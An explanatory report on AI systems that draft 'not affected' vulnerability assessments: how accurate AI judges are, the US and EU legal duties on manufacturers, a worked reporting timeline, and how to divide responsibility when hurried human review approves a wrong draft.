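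A judge can check every claim correctly and still miss a decisive mistake. In the nine cases where the analyst examined a newer version of the software that had already been fixed, its claims matched the log but described the wrong version. The judges accepted the wrong "not affected" status in all 28 of their reports on these cases, though at least two reports included a warning that the conclusion might not apply to older versions. A simple version check would have been more useful here than another AI opinion.

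The judges' feedback helped some analysts on a second attempt. With a panel of four judges, Qwen 3.8's balanced accuracy rose from 67% to 82%, and the share of exploitable flaws it found rose from 57% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved from 59% to 75% when it judged its own work, mainly because it stopped flagging libraries with no known flaw. But five of the 18 pairings of an analyst with a judge or panel got worse, by up to three percentage points.

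The judges on the panel that helped Qwen most gave scores that were only weakly related to correctness. Barsch and colleagues suggest that part of the gain came from prompting the analyst to look again. They did not test a second attempt without feedback, which would have shown how much the judges themselves contributed.

Agreement among several AI judges is also weak evidence if they share the same blind spots. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents endorsed a nonexistent vulnerability before a single practical test disproved it.

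Barsch and colleagues present SCARVA as support for a human analyst, but they did not measure whether people make better decisions with its reports. A report that exposes an unsupported claim could help a reviewer reject a wrong draft. But a high score on a wrong "not affected" draft could make the reviewer more likely to accept it, because a second AI system would appear to confirm that the product is safe.

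## What the law requires of the manufacturer

The US and EU laws described here require manufacturers to watch for vulnerabilities in their products, fix the dangerous ones and, for many products, report attacks within 24 hours. They do not require a person to make or approve each assessment. The manufacturer's duties are the same whether an expert or an AI system makes a mistake in an assessment.

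| Law | What it covers | Applies from | Must a person make the assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B (US) | Medical devices that can connect to the internet | 29 March 2023 | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Most other connected hardware and software | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for most other duties | No |
| Product Liability Directive (EU) | Injury and damage caused by defective products, including software | Products marketed after 8 December 2026 | No |
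| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | High-risk AI systems | See below | Probably does not cover a drafting tool |

### Medical devices in the United States

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, printed as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code, applies to companies that ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to clear or approve a "cyber device". This is a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattacks. The company must

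- submit a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities "in a reasonable time", with a procedure for coordinated disclosure;
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure;
- issue patches on a regular cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks;
- provide an SBOM.

These duties begin when a manufacturer applies to the FDA. Section 524B does not cover a scanner that the FDA cleared in 2015 unless the manufacturer makes a new submission for it, although the FDA keeps its older powers over such devices. Because devices stay in use for so long, a team may find the same flawed component both in devices that section 524B covers and in older ones that it does not.

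The statute doesn't explain how to decide whether a vulnerability is unacceptable. The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) gives nonbinding advice on this. It classes a risk as controlled or uncontrolled according to how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how badly a patient could be hurt. If the risk is uncontrolled, the manufacturer should fix it promptly and report the correction to the FDA under a regulation known as Part 806.

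According to the National Law Review's summary, the FDA does not intend to enforce this reporting duty if the manufacturer knows of no deaths or serious adverse events linked to the vulnerability, tells customers within 30 days of learning about it, and fixes it within 60 days. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should also take part in an organisation that shares information about threats.

Thirty days is enough time for an expert to review a draft, as long as it doesn't wait in a queue. If a wrong "not affected" draft waited five weeks behind the "affected" ones, the manufacturer would miss the deadline for telling customers before anyone read it.

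The FDA also regulates how device companies manage quality. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's edition of the agency's latest advice on device applications, notes that cybersecurity belongs in the quality system, including the processes a company uses after a device is on the market. The FDA's current quality rules build on the international standard ISO 13485, which requires companies to validate the software they use in their quality systems. That probably includes a tool that drafts vulnerability assessments. The manufacturer would need evidence that the tool is fit for this use, and a single accuracy score of 86% would be weak support.

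### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, including components sold separately. Article 2(2) excludes products that fall under the EU's two regulations on medical devices and in vitro diagnostics because, according to Recital 25, those regulations already require manufacturers to manage risks and take IT security measures.

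The Act therefore does not cover a hospital scanner, but it can cover an industrial controller, a router or a general-purpose software library sold to device makers. A company that makes both hospital scanners and office software may have to apply different rules to the same notification.

From 11 December 2027, Article 13 and Annex I require manufacturers to

- keep an SBOM that covers at least the top-level dependencies, meaning the components the product uses directly;
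- address vulnerabilities without delay, in proportion to the risk;
- test and review the product's security regularly;
- report a flaw in a component to whoever maintains it, and share any fix they develop;
- publish details of a fixed vulnerability once an update is available;
- document the vulnerabilities they learn of and relevant information from others.

Manufacturers must do this for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. The minimum SBOM may not include enough detail for an AI assessment, because a flawed library can be several levels below the components the SBOM lists.

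The Act does not require manufacturers to publish "not affected" statements. Its disclosure duties concern fixed vulnerabilities, attacks and severe incidents. But the decision behind such a statement has legal consequences, because a manufacturer that considers its product unaffected will not prepare a fix.

The decision also affects sales, because manufacturers will be allowed to sell only products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", and this rule applies to each unit. The European Union defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an attacker could use effectively "under practical operational conditions", which is close to what a VEX status records. If the AI wrongly clears a product and nobody notices, every unit that leaves the factory afterwards could break the rule.

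These duties do not specify who or what must judge a vulnerability. The Act comes closest to requiring human involvement in two other places. Article 13(17) requires manufacturers to let users contact them by means other than automated tools. Recital 23, which is not binding on its own, states that manufacturers should make sure their staff have the skills to comply. A company could therefore let an AI system assess vulnerabilities unaided and still comply, provided the company handled them "effectively". Given the error rates in VEX-Bench and SCARVA, it would be hard to argue that this approach is effective for products where a missed flaw could do serious damage.

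### Reporting an attack within 24 hours

*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a page from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, confirms that the reporting duties in Article 14 began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Manufacturers do not have to report a vulnerability that nobody has exploited, even if it is critical.

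Reports go through one online platform to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the information required at each stage. For an exploited vulnerability, the main items are:

| Deadline | Report | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware | Early warning | Manufacturer, product, a title, and the EU countries where the product is available, if known |
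| 72 hours after becoming aware | Notification | General nature of the flaw and the attack, measures taken, and what users can do |
| 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Final report | Full description, severity, impact, details of the remedy, and the attacker if known |

For a severe incident, the final report is due one month after the 72-hour notification. The early warning requires so little information that a team can send it before understanding the flaw, and the CVE number is optional at that stage. ENISA offers no API for submitting reports, so a company's software can prepare the contents but cannot send them directly.

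The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. Article 14(8) sets no deadline in hours for this. If the manufacturer takes too long, the CSIRT may inform users itself.

These duties cover older products than the rest of the Act does, including products already on the market. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that they continue after the manufacturer has stopped supporting a product. A manufacturer that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Micro and small enterprises cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

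### What starts the clock

The reporting period starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the attack. The law firm Jones Day (2026) explains that, under the European Commission's guidance of July 2026, a manufacturer becomes aware once an initial assessment has given it "a reasonable degree of certainty" that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in its product. Neither a supplier's notification nor an unconfirmed customer complaint normally starts the period, but a manufacturer that receives such a complaint should begin its initial assessment promptly.

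When the flaw is in a component, this initial assessment overlaps with the VEX status. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a manufacturer does not have to report a component's vulnerability if attackers cannot exploit it in its own product, for instance because the vulnerable code is unreachable. The same applies if attackers have exploited the flaw elsewhere but not in that product. The firm describes exploitability as "a judgement someone has to make quickly and justify afterwards".

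A wrong "not affected" draft could therefore lead a manufacturer to believe that it has nothing to report. It is less clear whether the mistake also delays the legal deadline. On a literal reading, a manufacturer that sincerely believes its product is unaffected is not reasonably certain of an attack. An authority could answer that the manufacturer already had the evidence and failed to assess it properly. The second argument seems stronger if the manufacturer relied only on an AI draft that nobody had checked.

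### Liability for defective products

Public authorities enforce the two laws above, whereas the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, lets injured people claim compensation. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026.

The Directive covers products placed on the market "after 8 December 2026". The original wording was "after 9 December 2026", but the old directive covers only products marketed before 9 December, so products marketed on that day would have fallen under neither. A correction published on 7 May 2026 fixed this, though the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*, still gives the original date.

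Software now counts as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. The manufacturer is liable even if it was not at fault, so an injured patient's claim does not depend on whether a qualified expert approved the assessment or whether the AI was usually right.

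Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect results from missing software updates that were needed for safety and within the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates. A wrong "not affected" status can lead directly to a missing update of this kind.

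Another defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This would be difficult to use if a supplier had already reported the flaw. Article 13 also prevents the manufacturer from reducing its liability on the ground that a third party, such as an attacker, contributed to the damage. The manufacturer may pay less if the injured person was partly at fault.

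The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
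- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions, but it would need to explain why it cleared the product. A fluent paragraph from a model with no access to the source code would help little. The manufacturer could also have to disclose the AI's draft, the reviewer's notes and any audit results.

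Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of non-professional data. Hospitals and factories therefore cannot use it to recover their own losses, such as the cost of a disconnected scanner, though they may have a claim under their contracts. Claims generally expire ten years after the product went on the market, which is half the working life of some medical devices.

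### Whether the AI Act requires human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stay aware of automation bias. These requirements fit the reviewer's task well, but they apply only to high-risk systems.

Article 6 classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. Systems for certain listed uses, such as recruitment or the safety of critical infrastructure, can also be high-risk. An internal tool like CVE-LLM probably fits neither group, because it runs on the manufacturer's own computer, not in the scanner, and drafts text for the company's experts.

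The answer could change if a company built a similar system into a medical device to decide which security protections to switch on. An operator that used AI to manage the safety of a power or water network would also need to look more closely. Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every output.

Under the 2024 text of the AI Act, the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A manufacturer whose tool might be high-risk should check which dates are in force. The dates don't affect tools outside the high-risk categories.

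### A worked case

Suppose a company sells an industrial gateway, a device that connects factory machines to a network, and puts a unit on the EU market in January 2027. On Monday 1 March, a supplier reports a flaw in the gateway's web server. The AI drafts a status of "not affected" on the grounds that the product never runs the vulnerable code. A reviewer accepts the draft, and the company publishes it. In fact, a remote maintenance feature does run the code, and attackers are already exploiting the flaw at one factory.

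| Date | Event | Legal effect under the Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The supplier's notification arrives and the company wrongly clears the gateway | No report due, as the company has no evidence of an attack |
| 10 March, 09:00 | The factory sends logs of an intrusion | The company should start its initial assessment |
| 10 March, 15:00 | An engineer confirms that the attackers used the flaw | The company is aware and the clock starts |
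| 11 March, 15:00 | | Early warning due |
| 13 March, 15:00 | | Notification due, although it is a Saturday |
| 24 March | An update is ready | The 14 days begin |
| 7 April | | Final report due |

The company must also inform affected users after 10 March, and it has to correct its published status.

The timetable would be less certain if the factory had sent the same logs on 3 March. A support employee might have looked up the CVE, seen "not affected" and closed the request. The company would then have held evidence of the attack for a week without assessing it, and an authority could argue that the 24 hours should have started on 3 March. To avoid this, the company could require that any report of an attack reopens the assessment, whatever the current status. If the team is unsure whether it must report the event, it can send a voluntary report. Under Article 17(4), reporting does not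 in itself increase the company's liability.

If the attackers made a machine start unexpectedly and it injured a worker, the worker could claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive. A court would examine whether the gateway was as safe as the worker could expect. The reviewer's approval would not be a defence, and the attackers' part in the injury would not reduce the claim. The factory could not claim under the Directive for its damaged machine, because it used the machine only for business.

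The Act's general duties to handle vulnerabilities do not yet apply in March 2027. If the same events happened in March 2028 with a gateway sold that January, the company would also have to address the flaw without delay. Any unit it sold after the flaw was wrongly cleared and before it was fixed might count as having a known exploitable vulnerability.

The Act's deadlines would not apply to an infusion pump. The EU's medical device rules have their own reporting system for serious incidents, covering harm or possible harm to health. In the United States, the FDA's 30-day and 60-day periods run from when the manufacturer learns of the vulnerability. They would end on 9 April and 9 May if counted from the confirmed attack on 10 March. But the manufacturer arguably learned of the vulnerability from the supplier on 1 March, in which case they would end on 31 March and 30 April. The nine days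 lost to the wrong clearance would then leave less time to warn customers and prepare a fix.

Much of this depends on being able to show who knew what, and when. The reporting platform does not record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the Act, so the company has to prove this from its own files. For this case, it would need:

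| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The supplier's notification and its time of arrival | When the company learned of the flaw |
| The AI's draft, its evidence and the model version | Why the system cleared the gateway |
| The reviewer's decision and what they checked | Whether the review was more than a formality |
| The SBOM and default settings of that software version | Whether the product was really affected |
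| The factory's messages and logs, with times | When evidence of the attack arrived |
| Notes from the initial assessment | When the company became reasonably certain |
| Each decision to report or not, with reasons | Why the company met or missed a deadline |
| Reports, customer messages and updates, with dates | What the company did after it knew |

Addleshaw Goddard advises companies to record their reasons even when they conclude that no report is necessary. When AI drafts the assessment, this record is the most likely to be missing, because a "not affected" status usually closes the case before anyone asks whether there is something to report.

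## Who answers for an approved assessment that proves wrong

The company answers to customers, regulators and courts for a wrong assessment, whoever approved it. Inside the company, the name on the approval doesn't reliably show who was responsible. The approver may have had little chance of noticing the mistake, and people who never saw the draft may have decided how much time the approver had to check it.

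### A 20-second approval

Suppose a manufacturer of patient monitors has an AI system that drafts assessments and one expert who reviews them. Her manager has set a target of 1,200 drafts a day. With 6 hours 40 minutes of review time, she has 20 seconds for each.

One AI-drafted assessment lists a monitor as unaffected because the product never runs the vulnerable code. That was true until last year, when the company added an optional remote service module that does run it. The AI learned its wording from older assessments, and the draft looks like dozens of others the expert has read that morning. She approves it, and four months later an attacker exploits the flaw in a hospital.

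| | Knew | Could have changed | Could have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | The draft's text, and that she had no time to look anything up | Her decision on this draft | This draft, if she was willing to miss the target |
| Manager | The target and the number of reviewers | The target, the queue and which drafts get a full check | Publication of unchecked drafts |
| Tool's builder | That the model receives no list of optional modules | The model's information and the warnings it gives | Use of the tool for this kind of clearance |
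| Company's leadership | The tool's error rate in trials and the cost of more reviewers | Budget and policy | The whole process |

The expert had the least power, but hers is the only name on the approval. She bears some responsibility, because she knew she was approving statements she had not checked. The manager bears more, because the target made a proper check impossible for nearly every draft. Checking 1,200 drafts at five minutes each would take 100 hours.

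Small changes to the facts would shift the blame. If the expert had had five minutes and a link to the module list but never opened the list, the approval would be mostly her fault. If she had warned her manager in writing that the pace was unsafe, the manager would be mostly to blame. If an outside supplier had replaced the model a week earlier without telling anyone, neither the expert nor her manager would have known that the drafts needed more care.

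### A named expert for every assessment

The best argument for individual approval is that the right answer often depends on context. Someone who knew the monitor might have remembered the new module. Stenberg sees the same weakness in AI-written reports about curl, describing them as polished and professional but "often wrong about security". A named expert can also refuse to sign, and can explain the decision when a hospital calls.

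Customers' trust is the other argument. Fox (2026), writing for Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that AI's speed cannot replace a process driven by people and trust. Her subject is disclosure, the handling of a new flaw from discovery to publication. A Spanish article on the same theme, MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), adds that experts still have to validate findings and judge their real impact.

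Red Hat's experience with Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that gives any local user full control of a machine, supports the point about trust. The flaw led to more than 1,300 support cases in the weeks after attack code appeared on 29 April 2026. In many of these cases, according to Red Hat, customers asked for official statements of assurance to show their senior managers. Red Hat described these cases while advertising a paid advisory service. It also sells the exploit intelligence feature that clears vulnerabilities automatically, so it does not always insist on a human decision.

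Copy Fail also shows a limit of individual approval. The Linux kernel project published the flaw on 22 April, one of 100 it published that day, with a description that alarmed nobody. Red Hat raised its severity rating only after the attack code appeared. An expert could have assessed the flaw carefully on 23 April and still needed to revise the assessment a week later, so the approval process has to include a way to reopen assessments.

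Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, disputes part of Red Hat's view in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*. He argues that confidentiality and coordination matter much less now that attackers can find the same flaws with their own models. But he considers assessing which flaws are real the new bottleneck, so his argument weakens the case for human-driven disclosure more than the case for human assessment.

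The main objection to individual approval is the number of experts it requires. The monitor company would need 15 experts instead of one to give each draft five minutes. Workloads are also rising. Red Hat triaged 7,722 vulnerabilities in 2025, and at its pace in the first half of May 2026, it would triage more than 17,000 a year. If a company requires a signature on every assessment but does not hire enough experts, they will sign assessments they have not checked.

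### People set the rules and audit the results

An expert who cannot check all 1,200 drafts can still decide which ones need checking. Under this approach, people set the rules for which assessments are routine, and the AI system issues those by itself. People also audit random samples and answer for the results.

In her 400 minutes a day, the expert could properly review 80 drafts. She could review 60 clearances that depend on how a product is configured and a random sample of 20 from the other 1,140 drafts. If she found no mistakes in the 300 drafts sampled over 15 working days, the company could estimate that the error rate among the routine drafts is below about 1%. It can't measure that rate from 1,200 hurried approvals a day.

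Existing practice offers some precedents for reducing review. FIRST's *Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT) Services Framework* (2020), a best-practice guide from the organisation that maintains CVSS, suggests sending suppliers' notifications automatically to the development teams of affected products, with only certain cases then going to the product security team. It also suggests that teams consider skipping the usual checks on reports from outside researchers with a good record. But both shortcuts lead towards a fix, whereas a "not affected" status usually closes the case, so skipping checks before assigning that status requires a much stronger record.

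The company also has to define "routine" correctly. The draft about the monitor would have looked routine under most rules. The company could have caught it with a rule to reopen every "code never run" clearance when a new module or software version ships.

Someone with real authority also has to be accountable for the results. In the interview *Bellini Capital CISO on AI security governance* (Zorz, 2026), the security chief Brian Blakley describes a measure that one company uses for its AI projects. It requires that material risks be addressed or "explicitly accepted by the accountable business owner". At the monitor company, an error rate just under 1% would still allow about 11 wrong drafts a day. An executive with the power to stop the system should have to accept that number in writing.

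### A sign-off that nobody has time to perform

Critics of token oversight argue that the 20-second approval is worse than useless if it makes an unsafe process look safe. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is the best-known account of the problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

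One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known about a recurring blockage for weeks and kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

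Her account of the 2009 Air France crash is even closer to AI-assisted review. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as the pilot gets a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. A supplier that requires an expert to verify every AI draft gains similar protection, even if it knows that customers review drafts in seconds.

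*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies and found that people are generally unable to provide the oversight required. It also found that requiring oversight makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them. Blame then moves from leaders and vendors to front-line staff. In *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), the Ford School reports that he described the same difficulty in overseeing Gmail's spam protection, where overseers are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

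Green would require institutions to show, before adopting an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that the planned oversight works. He accepts that relying mainly on an algorithm may be appropriate in some cases. The monitor company could apply his test by planting errors in the queue and measuring how many its expert catches when spending 20 seconds on each assessment.

There are good replies to both critics. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since machines cannot answer to society in the same way. She also points out that operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led technicians to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known.

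A wrong "not affected" status may also take months to discover, and hospitals rarely know who approved it, so public blame would probably fall on the manufacturer. The expert is more at risk of blame inside the company, where investigators might not look beyond the person who approved the status.

Green studied government decisions, and his proposal includes democratic review, which has no close equivalent in a private company. Even weak oversight can prevent some harm. In Bono's phishing trial, just over half of the analysts who saw the AI's wrong "not malicious" verdict still recognised the attack. Twenty seconds may be enough to notice that a comment names the wrong product. The critics therefore have a stronger case against counting such a brief review as a safeguard than against doing it at all.

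Work on meaningful human control, an idea that grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons, helps to separate real oversight from a formality. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in 2018:

- **Tracking:** the people and machines together must respond to the facts and human reasons that matter.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in the system's design or use must understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for its effects.

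The 20-second review fails the tracking condition because adding the remote service module did not change its outcome. A rule that reopens old clearances when a module ships would meet the condition in this case, even without a person approving each draft, so meaningful control doesn't always require individual approval. However, the conditions are abstract, and the tracing condition does not settle how to divide blame when several people understood the risk.

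### What professional standards require

Professional guidance covers roles in vulnerability handling but leaves companies a lot of freedom over approval. ISO/IEC 30111 (*Information technology*, 2019), the international standard for processing and fixing reported vulnerabilities, has clauses on leadership, policy and "organizational roles, responsibilities, and authorities". According to a summary by Security Boulevard (2021), the product security team tracks flaws in suppliers' components and notifies the product divisions, which help develop the fix. Customer support then sends out the advisory.

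This division of work works well when a product is affected. But a "not affected" status requires no fix, so the product division may never see the case, even though its engineers are the most likely to know about an optional module.

FIRST goes into more detail on who decides what:

| Decision | Who decides, according to FIRST |
|---|---|
| Product security policies | The organisation's leadership |
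| Whether a fix is ready | The responsible quality assurance engineer or team |
| Whether to accept the risk of a flaw not fixed in time | A role with that authority, such as the chief information security officer |
| Whether to publish an advisory | Reviewers whom the company defines |
| Whether to reject a reported vulnerability | The company chooses a mechanism, with no role named |

A company could follow this guidance and still require sign-off only to release a fix, not to clear a product. Requiring the same authority for both decisions would be safer.

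FIRST also recommends that the team be independent enough to be objective and report to an executive who confirms its authority. Some companies instead have product division staff do the assessments, and FIRST warns that the central security team does not control these staff. If the monitor expert worked in such a division, the central team could not lower her target.

The guide's metrics for discovery and release include the time to triage and the share of impact assessments finished on time, but none of them counts rejected vulnerabilities that later proved real. A manager could meet all these targets even if reviewers spent only 20 seconds on each assessment.

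FIRST recommends that everyone who took part in the remediation and communication meet after a serious mistake. A literal reading could leave out the manager who set the pace and the people who built the tool, but they should attend too.

### Who can change the rules and stop publication

The manager in the example could raise the daily target alone, while the expert could not lower it. A company could correct this imbalance by deciding in advance who has authority over each step:

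| Decision | Who should decide | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the share of drafts that get a full check | Head of product security and a quality manager, jointly | Audit results and a written reason |
| Raise the daily target | The same two people | A test with planted errors at the new pace |
| Stop a "not affected" statement | Any reviewer | Only a note that the evidence is missing or unchecked |
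| Override a reviewer's stop | An engineer who knows the product | Evidence, recorded under the engineer's name |
| Suspend the whole system | Head of product security | An error rate above a limit set in advance |

The right to stop publication should be stronger for clearances than for warnings, because delaying a clearance only means that hospitals keep seeing the alert, while delaying a warning leaves them exposed. A clearance can therefore stay "under investigation" until someone checks it, but a stopped warning should go to a second expert within hours.

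The right to stop a draft means little if reviewers are penalised for using it. The daily target should fall when reviewers stop drafts, and the system should not publish leftover drafts at the end of the day.

### What the approval log should record

An ordinary log would show that the expert approved the draft about the monitor. A better one would also show the conditions in which she did so:

| Item | Entry in this case | Why it matters |
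|---|---|---|
| Original draft | "Not affected", code never run | Preserves the AI's answer even if someone edits it |
| Model and instructions | Exact versions of both | Helps find other drafts with the same fault |
| Evidence | Three past assessments, all older than the new module | Shows that nothing current supported the status |
| Time spent | 20 seconds | Too short to open another record |
| Changes and checks | None | Separates acceptance from verification |
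| Review rule | 1,200 drafts a day, with the manager's name | Identifies who set the pace |

The last item is the easiest to leave out and the most useful for assigning responsibility fairly. It would show an investigator that a seemingly careless approval was made on a working day when careful approval was impossible.

A team can also use the log to spot a failing review process before anyone gets hurt. Suppose an audit finds that 5% of the AI's drafts are wrong, or about 60 of each day's 1,200. If the expert changes only six drafts a day, she is catching at most 10% of the mistakes.

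Time spent is weaker evidence of a careful review. An expert who knows a device well may correctly approve a familiar draft in 20 seconds, while someone who leaves a draft open during lunch will record a long review time. If managers reward long review times, reviewers will keep drafts open longer. Short times are therefore a reason to look at the workload, but not enough to discipline anyone.

### What a supplier must disclose about model updates

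A manufacturer that buys its AI model from another company can't keep an accurate log unless the supplier tells it when the model changes. The contract should require the supplier to provide:

- a fixed identifier for each version, and notice before a new one takes over;
- a description of changes to the model, its built-in instructions and its safety filters;
- test results for missed vulnerabilities and false alarms separately;
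- known weaknesses, such as drafts based on the wrong software version;
- enough time to keep using the old version while the manufacturer tests the new one.

Suppliers may resist some of this because details of training and filters can be trade secrets. But the manufacturer mainly needs to know that something changed and how that affected results, and a supplier can disclose both without revealing its methods.

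Notice of model updates alone may not be enough. Zorz reports that Blakley's team tests for silent ones. A product security team could run the same solved cases every week, several times each to allow for normal variation, and pause automatic publication if the statuses shift.

When a manufacturer builds its own tool, as Siemens Healthineers did, no contract requires the developers to tell reviewers about changes, so company policy should require it. In the monitor case, one sentence from the developers saying that the model had no information about optional modules could have led the manager to send such drafts for a full check.

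### What customers are told about AI use

Some companies already tell customers how they use AI in security work. In its product security report for 2025, Red Hat describes using AI tools to speed up reviews of its products' security design, in a process with several human steps. Such a general description helps customers understand the company's methods, but a hospital can't use it to judge a particular "not affected" statement.

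A note on the statement would be more useful if it described what the expert checked. For the monitor, an accurate note would have read: "An AI system drafted this assessment. An expert read it but did not check the device's configuration." Few companies would want to publish this note, which is a good reason to draft it before deciding whether 20 seconds of review is enough. After a proper review, the note could list the software version and settings the expert examined.

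The words "reviewed by an expert" would be accurate but misleading in this case. The label "AI-generated" alone would also give customers little information, and might lead them to distrust sound assessments, much as some participants in Iannone and colleagues' experiment judged patches less favourably when they were labelled as AI-written.

Customers need a contact at the company who can reopen the case and retrieve the evidence. They do not need the reviewer's name, and disclosing it could expose an employee to blame for a process that others designed.

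A manufacturer should also avoid a general warning that AI output may contain errors and that customers should verify it. Such a warning would shift the blame to hospital staff, who are even less able to find the mistake than the expert.
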